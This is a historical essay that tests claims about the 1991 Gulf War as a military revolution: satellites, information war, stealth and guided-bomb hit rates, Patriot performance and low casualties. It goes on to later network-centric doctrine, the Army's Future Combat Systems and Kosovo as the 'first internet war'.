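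American forces had used weather and communications satellites in Vietnam, so the Gulf War was not the first to involve space. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *30 years later desert storm remains a powerful influence* quotes General Jay Raymond, the head of the US Space Force, as calling it the first time the United States had integrated its strategic space systems into a theatre of war. This more careful claim, about wide use, seems right. The satellites had been built mainly for the Cold War and nuclear deterrence, and commanders had nearly six months before the fighting began to learn how to use them. Iraq had almost no way of interfering with the satellites.

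Bruger makes the much larger claim that without satellites the war might have ended disastrously for the United States and its allies. But the coalition also had radar aircraft, reconnaissance aircraft, radio relays and complete control of the air, and Iraq had no satellites of its own. Without satellites the coalition would have lost time and probably some lives, but it is hard to see how Iraq could have won. Satellites also guided very few of the weapons. The Tomahawk cruise missile found its way by comparing the ground beneath it with a stored map, and planners had trouble preparing routes because the desert was so flat. The Navy added GPS to the missile after the war.

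McPeak's own account soon after the ceasefire gave space a small role. At a Pentagon briefing on 15 March 1991, transcribed as *Operation Desert Storm* (1991), he listed lessons of the war that included leadership, control of the air, improvisation, the combination of stealth with precision weapons, and above all well-trained people, but not satellites.

### The "first information war"

The "information war" label comes from the title of Alan Campen's *The First Information War* (1992), a book about communications, computers and intelligence systems in the Gulf. Campen was a retired Air Force colonel, and his publisher was the press of AFCEA, the professional association for military communications and electronics. Like the chemists of 1917, AFCEA's members had an interest in publicizing what their field had done.

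Campen argued that the war's outcome had depended as much on better management of knowledge as on the performance of people or weapons. Major YuLin Whitehead of the Air Force quotes this in her 1997 article *Information as a Weapon* but rejects the label, arguing that armies had lost wars for lack of knowledge many times before. She also separates two meanings of "information war". The first is using information to help ordinary forces fight, as when a satellite link carries a target's position to a pilot. The second is attacking the enemy's information, for example by corrupting its computers or feeding it falsehoods. Most people who called 1991 an information war were describing the first, which armies have done for as long as they have used scouts.

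The coalition did attack Iraq's information in one sense, by bombing telephone exchanges, relay towers and headquarters. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The New Waves of War*, planners had identified 78 command posts and communication links whose loss would paralyse Iraq, and within 28 minutes of the start of the war Iraqi units had lost contact with higher headquarters. The wartime records do not support such a complete collapse. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, collected many of them in a secret 1996 report and released a declassified version, *Operation Desert Storm*, in 1997. Air Force intelligence summaries described Iraq's air defence network as "crippled but information is still being passed" on the third day and "down but not out" on the fifth.

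Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, could still direct and supply many of his forces at the end of the air campaign. Whitehead notes that several analysts suspected he sent launch orders to his missile crews by courier, and that Baghdad still had enough contact with its army in Kuwait to order a withdrawal and move units to cover it. She also doubts that cutting an army's communications makes it stop fighting. German units in Normandy in 1944 often kept radio silence and still held the Allies for almost two months, because their training and habit of delegating decisions let them manage without constant orders.

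Campen later seemed less certain how much the first information war had settled. His *Information Operations May Find Definition and Validation in Iraq* (2003) described the new war in Iraq as the first opportunity to document information's role in making the armed services fight jointly.

### Stealth aircraft and guided bombs

The weapon most people remember from 1991 is the laser-guided bomb, which American aircraft had already used in Vietnam. A member of the aircraft's crew has to keep a laser beam on the target until the bomb lands, while a sensor in the bomb's nose steers it towards the reflected light. The method works very well in clear air, but cloud, smoke, dust and high humidity can block the beam or hide the target.

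The F-117 carried two of them. It was a stealth aircraft, with a shape and surface that reflected very little radar energy back, and it had first seen combat in Panama in 1989. McPeak told reporters that it made up 2.5 per cent of the coalition's fighters and bombers but struck 31 per cent of the targets attacked on the first day. As far as the Air Force knew, no Iraqi radar had tracked it.

By GAO's count, about 92 per cent of the munitions used in the campaign were older, unguided types and 8 per cent were guided. (Elsewhere in its report, GAO gives the ratio of guided to unguided munitions as 1 to 19, which would make the guided share 5 per cent.) Guided munitions accounted for about 84 per cent of munitions spending. An unguided bomb cost $649 on average, and a laser-guided bomb more than $30,000.

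McPeak thought the precision weapons had done the most important work, but guided and unguided bombs are difficult to rank because they had different uses. Pilots preferred guided bombs for small, hard targets such as bunkers and aircraft shelters, and unguided bombs for spread-out ones such as troop positions and supply dumps. GAO doubted that the coalition could have kept up more than five weeks of nearly continuous bombing with guided weapons alone, because it had comparatively few. Guided weapons were therefore only roughly halfway to wide use in 1991. McPeak said that American forces had dropped about 50 percent more by weight than in the whole Vietnam War, but most of the bombing was of a kind already used in that war.

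### Checking the hit rates

The Air Force commissioned the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a large independent study of its own performance, modelled on the Strategic Bombing Survey of 1945. The survey's staff had exceptional access to people and records, and their database of missions became the main source for GAO's later work. They agreed with the Pentagon, which told Congress that 1,634 of the 2,040 bombs dropped by F-117s had hit, or 80 per cent.

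GAO reviewed the F-117 wing's own records and found that 535 of the 1,677 reported hits, roughly a third, had either no video to support them or something in the file that contradicted them. Some rested only on the pilot's word, and for others an analyst had noted that the bomb was a dud, fell short or hit the wrong bunker. The wing had also loosened its definition of a hit. In peacetime training, a bomb that landed more than three feet from its aiming point was a gross error, but during the war officers counted a hit whenever they thought the bomb had probably hurt the enemy. Among hits with a recorded distance, bombs landed an average of 13 metres from the aiming point, though half landed within about five metres.

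If every doubtful hit was really a miss, the rate was about 55 per cent, so the true figure lay between 55 and 80 per cent. A planner also needs to know how often an aircraft sent to a target drops its bombs at all. On a quarter of its planned strikes the F-117 did not, usually because of cloud. GAO multiplied the two:

chance that a planned strike hits = chance of dropping × chance of hitting

This gives a range from 0.75 × 0.55, or 41 per cent, to 0.75 × 0.80, or 60 per cent. In its covering letter, GAO compares this range with the Pentagon's 80 per cent as if both were hit rates, which makes the exaggeration look bigger than it was. The Pentagon's figure should be compared with 55 to 80 per cent. The Pentagon replied that even two bombs in five on target was a huge advance, because a laser-guided bomb typically lands within feet of its aiming point, and aircraft without guided weapons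 could not repeat such results. That is a reasonable answer on accuracy, but it does not support the original 80 per cent figure.

Lockheed, which built the aircraft, went further, advertising that thirty F-117s had struck 37 important targets at the start of the war and "collapsed Saddam Hussein's air defense system". The wing recorded hits on 21 of the 37. Fifteen of the targets belonged to the air defence system, and the F-117s hit nine of them. Intelligence analysts later assessed eleven of the fifteen and recommended attacking eight again. On the first night of the war, 167 other aircraft struck air defence targets too, so the F-117's share of the credit is unknown.

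Iraq never shot down or damaged an F-117, but this is weaker evidence for stealth than it seems, because the aircraft flew only at night and at medium altitude, where every type was fairly safe. F-111Fs and F-16s, which radar could see, flew at least as many strikes at night and also lost no aircraft. On the third day, 72 F-16s attacked targets in and around Baghdad, a few of them in the centre, so the Air Force was wrong to say that the F-117 was the only aircraft its planners had dared to send there. The risk was real, however, because two of the F-16s were shot down and the planners did not send conventional aircraft downtown again.

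Texas Instruments sold its newest guidance kit with the slogan "one target, one bomb". In May 1991 a senior Air Force official said that a target the size of an aircraft shelter had taken 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and 300 in Vietnam, and now took one. This became one of the best-known claims about the war. GAO looked at twenty bridges, bunkers, shelters and similar targets that aircraft had attacked with the new kit. Each had received at least two bombs, the average was four, and one had received ten.

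The Pentagon pointed out that hardened targets usually need more than one bomb even when the first hits, and GAO agreed. But some of the extra bombs were wasted. At Tallil airfield, at least seven hit one bunker, although cockpit video showed that the third and fourth had done enough damage. Planners had not seen or understood the video in time. Good information management had supposedly won the war, yet slow information caused part of the gap between the slogan and the record, though four bombs was still a large improvement on 300.

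The Air Force's supporters were furious about GAO's study. *GAO Launches a Dud*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said it was difficult to imagine worse military advice, because an earlier summary of the study had left the impression that stealth and guided weapons performed no better than older, cheaper systems. GAO's evidence could not show that. Analysts had assessed damage at only 357 of the 862 strategic targets it studied, usually after several types of aircraft had bombed the same place, so nobody could tell which bomb had done what. On 22 targets that both types attacked with the same bombs, crews of the conventional F-111F reported hitting on 95 per cent of strikes and crews of the stealth F-117 on 79 per cent. But the F-111Fs dropped more bombs on each strike, and nobody could check the crews' reports. GAO conceded that some of the new weapons may well have performed better than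 anything before them. Its case against specific claims about the weapons is strong, but its case that cost made no consistent difference to performance rests on much poorer data.

According to *Air Power Promises*, Eliot Cohen, the historian who directed the Air Force's survey, thought air power had crossed some thresholds that suggested a transformation of war, but that a true revolution would also need mature technology, new ways of operating and new kinds of organisation. The label has lasted anyway. In February 2026, the Air & Space Forces Association's *Desert Storm 35* billed the war as "a turning point in warfare". Its panellists included the officer who drew up the daily attack plans and the pilot who dropped the first bomb.

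### Scuds and Patriots

Iraq fired Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at cities in Israel and Saudi Arabia. The coalition put about three times the planned effort into hunting the launchers. McPeak showed reporters film of attacks on launchers and said that launches had fallen from about five a day in the first ten days to about one a day in the last month. GAO found that the hunt had produced no confirmed kills of mobile launchers. The hunt could still have reduced launches, since crews who are hiding from aircraft fire less often, but the fall may also have had other causes, such as Iraq saving its missiles.

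The Patriot was the last defence against the Scuds. The Army had designed it to shoot down aircraft, later adapted it to intercept missiles, and first used it against them in combat in this war. In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers at the factory that it had intercepted all but one of the Scuds it had engaged. The Army lowered its estimates of the Patriot's success after the war. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied television footage of the interceptions and concluded that Patriots had destroyed very few warheads, perhaps none. The missile's defenders replied that news cameras record too few frames per second to show what happens at such speeds.

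The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a success. A Patriot explodes near its target and sprays it with fragments, which can break up the missile's body but leave the warhead to fall on the city below. Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to reach further, and many broke apart on the way down, so a Patriot might chase a piece of the tail. An operator who saw an explosion in the right place had reason to report an interception, even if the warhead went on to hit a street. The two sides never agreed on a figure. Thirty years later, the U.S. Air Force Academy article still describes the Patriot as having been used to "intercept and defeat" Scuds.

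### Why the coalition lost so few people

Surprisingly few coalition soldiers died in the war. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) puts the losses at 240 out of 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its quick victory of 1967, and less than a twentieth of Germany's when it overran Poland and France in 1939 and 1940. Many of the best-known American analysts had published casualty estimates before the war. The closest was three times too high, most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were reportedly more than 200 times too high.

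Stephen Biddle, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, thought the two usual explanations were both wrong. The first was technology, especially air power. McPeak had voiced a similar private view at his briefing, when he called Iraq's the first field army in history to be "defeated by airpower". Biddle objected that too much of that army had survived the bombing, including about 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, had lost fewer than a quarter of their tanks. Many conscripts at the border gave up at once, but Guard units stayed and fought.

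His main example is the battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map. On the afternoon of 26 February, in a sandstorm, three American cavalry troops ran into a dug-in Guard brigade. One troop, with nine tanks and twelve other fighting vehicles, destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about forty minutes. Iraqi soldiers kept firing as tanks drove past them, and they counter-attacked after dark. In all, the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one of its crew.

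Better tanks alone do not explain this either. The US Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army did, although theirs dated from the 1960s and lacked the Army's thermal sights and modern armour.

The second usual explanation is that the Iraqis were inept. Biddle quotes John Mueller, the scholar of public opinion, who wrote that "the Americans gave a war and no one showed up." Biddle agrees that the Iraqis fought badly: they dug poor positions, had little warning of attacks, shot inaccurately and neglected their vehicles. But many earlier armies had been just as unskilled, and no opponent had beaten them while taking so few losses.

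He concluded that the two causes worked together. Mistakes are much more dangerous against new weapons than they were against old ones, so an army that makes many mistakes now loses almost everything and inflicts almost no losses in return. He tested this with a computer simulation of 73 Easting that the military had built from detailed records. When he took away the Americans' advanced technology and kept the Iraqis' mistakes, American losses rose about tenfold. He also took away the mistakes, so that Iraqi crews kept their own weapons but fought as well as American crews, and concluded that a coalition facing such an enemy would probably have lost at least as many people as analysts had predicted.

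Several scholars disagreed with Biddle, who answered them at length in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). Daryl Press argued that the coalition had more advantages than it needed, and that either its technology or its skill alone would have been enough. His evidence that skill was enough was a fight in Kuwait's Burqan oilfield, where Marines with old equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss. For technology, he cited Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired at American ones from close range and failed to stop them.

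Biddle's answer on Burqan is convincing. The Marines there were mostly defending, which is much easier than attacking prepared positions, as most of the ground war required. When the Marines did attack such positions, they had modern aircraft overhead. His answer on Wadi al-Batin is stronger still. At least 76 Iraqi tanks scored only between four and eleven hits at point-blank range, so the battle shows little about what a skilled enemy could have done. The American tanks were not invulnerable, since four were destroyed.

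But Biddle and Press were partly answering different questions. Press wanted to explain why the war was so one-sided, and counted Israel's victory in 1967 as another war of the same kind. Biddle wanted to explain why the coalition's loss rate was a tenth of Israel's. Press is probably right that the coalition had much more of an advantage than it needed to win. In 2001 he went on to argue that air power had not been decisive.

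Mahnken and Watts (1997), in *What the Gulf War Can (and Cannot) Tell Us*, offered another explanation, "situation awareness", meaning that one side's crews and commanders understood what was happening around them much better than the other's. This is the closest any of the scholars came to Campen's idea of an information war. It does not obviously conflict with Biddle's account, because poor awareness was one of the Iraqi mistakes he had modelled. Thomas Keaney, who had helped write the Air Force's survey, gave most of the credit to air technology.

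The simulation is the weak point in Biddle's case. It represented one battle, and its results depend on how it modelled gunnery, armour and human error. He admitted that a simulation is not reality and used it alongside the history. No real battle of 1991 could have settled the matter, because the coalition never met a skilled enemy. GAO thought the lessons of the air war were limited for similar reasons, because the terrain and climate mostly suited air attack, the coalition had months to prepare, and the Iraqis hardly used electronic countermeasures or their own air force.

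By 1996, Biddle wrote, the low losses had persuaded most American planners that a revolution in military affairs was under way, in which precision strikes and superior information would replace the large tank battles they had expected. If Biddle was right that the low losses depended on training as well as technology, an army that cut training to buy new weapons would be giving up one of the two causes of the 1991 result.

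## What the Gulf War led armed forces to buy, 1991–2009

The low losses of 1991 made the idea of a revolution in military affairs popular among American planners, but Soviet theorists had been discussing such a change since the mid-1970s, according to *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, a study from CSBA, a Washington defence institute. They expected precise weapons, wide-area sensors and computerised command to transform fighting, and they feared that the United States would achieve this first.

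Andrew Marshall noticed the Soviets' anxiety. He ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon staff that compared American forces with those of rivals. His office first concluded that the United States should invest more in these systems to worry the Soviets further. He later set out to learn whether the Soviets were right. He was discussing the question with his staff in December 1990, while American troops were still gathering in the Gulf. A week into the bombing, he asked how they would recognise a new blitzkrieg.

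### The revolution in military affairs

Marshall gave the task to Andrew Krepinevich, an Army lieutenant colonel on his staff, who finished in July 1992. In *The Military-Technical Revolution*, Krepinevich (2002) defines such a revolution as a fundamental change in how armies fight, which happens when new technology is built into military systems and combined with new ways of operating and new kinds of organisation. He thought this could increase military effectiveness tenfold or more. His model was the period between the world wars. Several countries had tanks, aircraft and radio by 1940, but Germany had reorganised its army around them much better than the others, and France suffered for failing to adapt.

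He expected an army fighting in the new way to start by building a detailed picture of its enemy's leadership, communications, power supply and key forces, while hiding its own. Accurate long-range weapons would then strike all these targets across the country at about the same time. Armies had usually had to defeat the enemy's forces before they could reach such targets. If they no longer had to, a war might open with attacks that had previously come last.

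Krepinevich compared the Gulf War to Cambrai, the 1917 battle in which the British first attacked with tanks in large numbers, and suggested that the military revolution had reached about the equivalent of the early 1920s. American forces had needed nearly six months to connect their systems, and had then realised only a fraction of the systems' potential. Iraq had neglected many simple countermeasures, and he expected later enemies to use decoys, tunnels, jamming and mobile weapons, or to acquire nuclear weapons. Marshall's circle later replaced "military-technical revolution" with "revolution in military affairs", because readers kept assuming that the technology was the revolution.

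The assessment was therefore much more modest than the public label. It was also hard to test, because Krepinevich expected the decisive demonstration to come later and thought the whole change might take decades, while the armed forces had to decide what to buy long before then.

### Network-centric warfare

In the US Naval Institute's journal in January 1998, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka proposed a way to carry out the revolution. They drew on the example of firms that had linked their suppliers, stock and sales so closely that they could respond to customers faster than anyone else, and had "locked out" their competitors. Cebrowski and Garstka thought that armed forces could do the same by connecting a network, or grid, of sensors to a grid of weapons through a third grid that carried information between them.

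In a 2001 report to Congress, summarised by AFCEA, the Pentagon argued that connected forces share more information, which improves its quality and gives everyone a similar picture of the battle. Units can then coordinate with each other without waiting for orders, which Cebrowski and Garstka called self-synchronisation. This speeds up decisions and makes missions more likely to succeed. In the extreme case, a force acts so quickly that it closes off each of the enemy's options before the enemy can use it, and the enemy gives up.

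They also relied on Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that the power of a network grows with the square of the number of devices on it. The rule comes from counting pairs:

possible links among n devices = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Ten devices can form 45 links and a hundred can form 4,950, which is 110 times as many. But most pairs of devices in an army have little reason to communicate, and the formula counts a useless link as equal to a vital one. Gunderson (2009), in *Network-Centric Warfare (NCW)*, mentions a rival estimate, n × log n, by which going from ten devices to a hundred multiplies the network's value only about twentyfold. He defends the theory and thinks the difference hardly matters. His more serious concession is that people can process only so much information, so extra data eventually makes decisions worse.

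Critics inside the armed forces responded within the year. In *The Implications of Network-Centric Warfare for United States and Multinational Military Operations*, a Naval War College paper, Kamradt and MacDonald (1998) pointed out that navies had long linked their ships and let captains act on a commander's general intent. They added that sensors can rarely reveal what an enemy intends. They also thought that a force trained for chaos can use any information it gets, while one trained and equipped to expect nearly perfect information faces disaster without it.

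T. X. Hammes, a Marine colonel, criticized the business analogy in *War Isn't A Rational Business*. A firm that loses its market closes, he argued, but an enemy can refuse to compete in the same business. He cites the Somali militias of 1993, who hid among the people of Mogadishu and surprised an American raiding force that had far better sensors. He also observes that Israel could decide faster than its Palestinian opponents during the uprising that began in 1987, but gained little from it because they were trying to outlast Israel's political will.

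His example from Iraq is weaker. He wrote in early 1998 that Saddam Hussein had escaped being locked out by ignoring American military superiority and then agreeing to weapons inspections at the last moment. But the United States had demanded those inspections, so its threat of force had worked, at least for some months.

### Joint Vision 2010, transformation and China

The Pentagon had already adopted the premise in *Joint Vision 2010*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's template for the future force. The Chiefs named four aims: precise attack, dominant manoeuvre, protection and efficient supply. All four depended on having better information than the enemy. The Chiefs designed this force for intense conventional war, but said it would also dominate every other kind of operation, including humanitarian assistance.

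Under Donald Rumsfeld, who became defence secretary in 2001, "transformation" became the favoured word. The Lexington Institute's *The Challenge and Promise of Network-Centric Warfare* describes it replacing the revolution in military affairs as the guiding rationale for most American defence projects, with network-centric warfare as one of its goals. Rumsfeld made Cebrowski head of a new Office of Force Transformation. In the foreword to the office's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, Cebrowski called the progress evident in Afghanistan and Iraq "most encouraging".

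Drawing on the Gulf War, China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, told them in January 1993 to prepare for local wars under modern, especially high-technology, conditions. For much of the Cold War they had prepared mainly to use very large numbers of troops to resist a Soviet invasion. Over the next decade China bought fighters, submarines, destroyers and air-defence missiles from Russia, and in 2004 it revised the aim again to stress information.

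The Gulf War better explains why China's new strategy focused on high technology than why China changed its strategy. China needed a new strategy regardless of the war because the Soviet Union had collapsed in 1991, and it had begun buying Russian-made Su-27 fighters before the commission met. Two later events probably did as much as the war to sustain military spending. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan during the crisis of 1996, and American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Unlike the Americans, Chinese officers had equipment similar to Iraq's, which gave them an additional reason to study the losing side.

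### Future Combat Systems: information instead of armour

The US Army committed most heavily to the theory. It had sent no units into combat during the 78-day air campaign over Yugoslavia in 1999, and critics mocked how slowly its forces had reached Albania. That October its new chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, promised that the Army would be able to put a brigade anywhere in the world in 96 hours, a division in 120 hours and five divisions in 30 days.

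RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army commissioned, traces what followed from this promise. Moving a brigade that fast meant moving it by air, so its vehicles had to be light. The M1 Abrams tank weighs more than 60 tons, and the Army wanted a replacement of about 20 tons that would fit in a C-130 transport aircraft. A vehicle that light could not carry enough armour to survive a serious hit, so its crew would have to find the enemy first and destroy it from a distance to avoid being hit. This approach, which the Army summed up as "see first, decide first, act first", required sensors everywhere and a network to connect them.

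Future Combat Systems was the programme to build all of this at once, as a complete brigade. At its largest it had eighteen systems, plus the network and the soldiers' equipment. The systems included armoured vehicles that shared common parts, among them a troop carrier and a self-propelled gun; four sizes of drone; several ground robots; sensors to leave on the battlefield; and a box of missiles that could be fired without a crew beside it. The Army hired Boeing to lead the design and integration of the systems.

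| Plan | Systems | Estimated procurement cost (2003 dollars) | First unit ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 14 | $59.1 billion | December 2010 |
| 2005 | 18 | $92.8 billion | December 2014 |
| 2007 | 14 | $87.5 billion | August 2015 |

Between 2003 and 2007, the estimated cost rose by almost half for the same number of systems, and the first unit was delayed by nearly five years. Including research and inflation, the Army's 2007 estimate was $160.9 billion.

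The weight limit was already in doubt before development formally began in May 2003. The Army set it at 19 tons (38,000 pounds), close to the most a C-130 could lift. In June 2002 its transport engineers had warned that a C-130 with combat armour and reserve fuel could bring only 34,000 pounds into a rough landing. Army vehicles also tend to gain about a quarter of their weight over their service lives. With half that growth, a C-130 could have carried one of the new vehicles only 30 nautical miles, even in ideal conditions. By April 2003 the contractors estimated that the vehicles would weigh at least 22.5 tons when partly dismantled.

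The C-130 was itself a stand-in for a vertical-takeoff aircraft that did not exist. Army planners had imagined using such aircraft to fly whole armoured brigades behind enemy lines. As the vehicles grew heavier, the aircraft would have needed to lift about 30 tons, while the Marines' V-22 could lift five tons.

The Army had more confidence in these ideas than its evidence justified, partly because of its war games. From 1997 it played a series of games set around 2020, in which most opponents were large conventional armies and American commanders had unprecedented knowledge of the battlefield. RAND found that some sponsors later treated the games as having validated the concepts. The games could not do that, because their designers had assumed that commanders would have excellent information.

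The network had problems too. It relied entirely on a new family of radios that another office was developing. For several years, the managers of that project and a related one barred their engineers from talking to their counterparts on Future Combat Systems because they worried that news of technical difficulties would spread. At times Future Combat Systems depended on more than a hundred other projects.

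In April 2009 Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, announced he was cancelling the Future Combat Systems vehicles and restructuring the rest of the programme. The Army had spent about $14 billion on it. Gates objected to the contractor's fees and to unanswered questions about the vehicles' design, but his main reason was that trading armour for information did not reflect what had happened in Iraq and Afghanistan. The plans also had no place for the mine-resistant trucks on which the Pentagon had by then spent $25 billion. These trucks were heavily armoured, slow to ship and nearly the opposite of what Shinseki had asked for.

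RAND concluded that the Army's intent was largely correct but that the execution faced too many challenges. This is generous, because RAND also found that the two most important requirements, carriage by C-130 and real-time intelligence about nearby enemies, had the weakest technical support. Better management would have made the failure cost less, but it could not have made a 19-ton vehicle safe from a bomb buried under the road. RAND's more useful advice was to have independent teams challenge a concept's technical assumptions before the Army builds a programme on it.

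Little of the programme survived. Gates wanted the Army to keep the best technologies, and according to the Lexington Institute's *Future Combat System*, the Army was to issue them to every combat brigade by 2025. Seven were originally meant for the first infantry brigades, but RAND reported in 2012 that only a few were still in development.

### The purchases that lasted

Marshall's circle was right about guided weapons, which made up about 8 per cent of the munitions used in the Gulf War, roughly a third of those NATO aircraft used over Yugoslavia in 1999, and about two-thirds of those used in the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

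The share of guided weapons rose mainly because the coalition used far fewer unguided ones. The number of guided weapons changed little, from somewhat under 18,000 in 1991 to just under 20,000 in 2003, while the number of unguided ones fell from more than 200,000 to fewer than 10,000. The 2003 campaign was shorter, and sanctions had left Iraq's army much weaker, so better weapons do not account for the whole drop. But the coalition in 2003 achieved a larger aim, overthrowing a government rather than driving an army out of Kuwait, with about an eighth as many munitions.

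The Joint Direct Attack Munition is a tail kit that steers an ordinary bomb to a set of coordinates using GPS. It cost roughly $20,000, less than the laser-guided bombs of 1991. It needs accurate target coordinates, but it works through the cloud that had often stopped the F-117 from attacking. American bombers first dropped it in combat in 1999, and the United States and many other countries still use it.

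Other purchases from the period are still in service. Link 16 is a radio link through which aircraft and ships share what their sensors detect, and Cooperative Engagement Capability lets one ship fire at a target that another is tracking. Both projects began before Cebrowski and Garstka wrote their article. The Army also still has its Strykers, wheeled armoured vehicles it bought in the early 2000s as a stopgap while it developed Future Combat Systems.

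Two Navy purchases of the period, the Littoral Combat Ship and the Zumwalt destroyer, did much worse. The Navy built three of the 32 Zumwalts it had once planned, and began retiring Littoral Combat Ships in 2021, years ahead of schedule.

The successful programs mostly improved weapons and aircraft the armed forces already had, and each was useful without the others. Future Combat Systems needed its vehicles, radios, sensors and doctrine to work together before any of them was useful.

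### Iraq, Lebanon and the defenders' reply

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 seemed to support the theory. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks with far fewer troops than the coalition had used in 1991. But information did not always reach the soldiers who needed it. In early April, an American battalion holding a bridge over the Euphrates south-west of Baghdad had little warning of the largest Iraqi counter-attack of the war. Its tanks and armoured vehicles gave it protection against surprise that light vehicles would not have given.

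The occupation provided much stronger evidence against the theory. About 140 American service members died before President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May 2003, and more than 4,000 had died by 2009, many of them from roadside bombs. Insurgents lived among civilians and looked like them until they attacked, so soldiers could know exactly where every friendly vehicle was and still not know who had buried a bomb. RAND judged that no intelligence then achievable at this level could replace physical protection.

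In the summer of 2006, Israel went to war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Israel's commanders had absorbed American ideas about striking an enemy's critical functions, and at first they relied mainly on air power. The air force destroyed many of Hezbollah's longer-range rockets early on, but Hezbollah fired about 4,000 rockets into Israel during the 34-day war and was still firing heavily on the last day. About 120 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

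Israel also struggled because its ground troops had spent years policing the Palestinian territories and had trained little for this kind of battle, and because its government hesitated over a ground offensive. American commanders nevertheless took the war as a warning. In 2008 General James Mattis told his staff to stop using "effects-based operations", a method of planning around an enemy's critical functions. The command he led had previously promoted the concept.

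Defenders of network-centric warfare replied that it was a theory of fighting other armies and that nobody had meant it for insurgencies. The reply is only partly convincing for Lebanon, where Hezbollah's fighters held prepared positions and fired guided anti-tank missiles, much as a regular army would. It also conflicts with what the theory's promoters had written. Army War College's *Network Centric Warfare* dates the Office of Force Transformation's booklet to January 2005, when the insurgency in Iraq was well under way. The Information Processor's blog post *Implementation of Network-Centric War (NCW)* (2006) reproduces a passage from the booklet that applies the theory to everything from major combat to stability and peacekeeping operations.

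The reply fits Future Combat Systems even less well. In 2002 its planners described enemies who would hide among civilians and attack from close by with simple weapons, much as happened in Iraq. But they assumed that a force able to beat a modern army could handle such enemies too. The Defense Intelligence Agency objected to this in its comments on the 2005 requirements. The Army's requirements office answered that the review covered only the most important requirements, and that it had not assumed its sensors would identify every threat.

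Gunderson defends the theory differently, arguing that it was sound but that the Pentagon never practised it, because it built expensive private networks and cut its people off from the public internet. He thinks al-Qaeda did practise it, using ordinary commercial technology to let scattered groups act independently towards a shared aim. His criticism of procurement is fair, and several government reviews had already made it. But al-Qaeda's secrecy, its willing recruits or its enemies' inability to find it might explain its attacks without a theory of networks. Its branch in Iraq had also lost much of its ground by 2009.

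The defenders' best evidence comes from American special operations forces in Iraq. Under General Stanley McChrystal, they put analysts, drone crews and raiding teams on a shared network, so documents and phones captured in one raid could lead to another the same night. As a result, they carried out many times more raids. Violence in Iraq fell sharply from 2007, but by then the United States had also sent some 30,000 extra troops and many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda, so it is hard to say how much the raids contributed.

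## Kosovo as the first internet war, and the social media wars after it

When journalists called Kosovo the first internet war in 1999, they mostly meant what civilians, reporters, governments and hackers did on the public internet during the bombing. Network-centric warfare, by contrast, concerned the armed forces' own networks.

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, which was then part of Yugoslavia. About nine in ten people in Kosovo were ethnic Albanians. Serbian forces were fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army, a separatist guerrilla movement, and driving Albanian civilians from their homes. When peace talks failed, NATO began bombing on 24 March to make Slobodan Milosevic, Yugoslavia's president, withdraw his forces.

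Lasica (1999) wrote in *Conveying The War In Human Terms* that within a week of the first bomb, people were calling the conflict the first internet war. He thought the label "overstates the case" but was not far from the truth. The technology magazine WIRED had suggested the name before the bombing, in January 1999, according to the historian Elisa Satjukow (in *Towards a History of Deep Europe*). In July 1998, the Belgrade magazine Vreme had already called Kosovo the first real war that people could follow "online" (Stanojevic 1998, in *Kos.Net*).

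Objections to the label also came early. In *The Myth of the Internet War*, published on Slashdot during the bombing, the columnist Jon Katz argued that Kosovo was a television war, like most modern wars. He thought three images had shaped it: bombs falling towards their targets, three captured American soldiers with bruised faces, and columns of refugees.

### Mexico and Bosnia

The main rival to Kosovo as the first internet war is the Zapatista rising of January 1994, when indigenous rebels seized towns in Chiapas, in southern Mexico. In the RAND study *The Zapatista "Social Netwar" in Mexico*, Ronfeldt, Arquilla and colleagues (1998) called it a seminal case of "netwar", meaning conflict in which scattered groups use networks to act together. *The internet is real life after all* (2022), from the newsletter Links I Would Gchat You, described it as the first "social media war".

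The fighting in Chiapas lasted less than two weeks, and the internet mattered mainly afterwards, when supporters abroad put pressure on the Mexican government. At first the rebels' spokesman, Subcommander Marcos, had his statements typed and carried by hand to newspaper editors. The statements began to appear on a website in the autumn of 1994, and *Mexico's Virtual Guerrillas* (Mother Jones, 1995) reported that the site received about 400 visits a day.

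During the Bosnian war of 1992–95, antiwar groups across the former Yugoslavia kept in touch through a simple computer network called ZaMir ("for peace"), and people in besieged Sarajevo used the internet to reach the outside world. Kosovo was therefore not the first war in which people used the internet, but many more people used it then, which is the better argument for the label.

### Emails, websites and a videotape

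Ordinary people wrote about the war as it happened. A sixteen-year-old Albanian girl in Kosovo, using the name Adona, emailed a young reporter in California about gunshots and people running with suitcases, and the websites of CNN and American public radio published the exchange. A Belgrade student named Slobodan described an air raid to Nettime, an international mailing list for artists and activists, a few hours after it woke him. Father Sava Janjic, a Serbian Orthodox monk in Kosovo, used his own mailing list to relay reports from Serbs and Albanians. *kosovo/internet* (Casimir, 1999) found him as critical of Milosevic as of NATO's air strikes.

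Milosevic's government took B92, an independent Belgrade radio station, off the air on 24 March. Its staff kept publishing bulletins through a server in the Netherlands until the police closed the station on 2 April. One editor told Lasica that the website had received roughly 8 million hits in five days. A hit is a request for a single file, so opening one illustrated page could produce a dozen hits.

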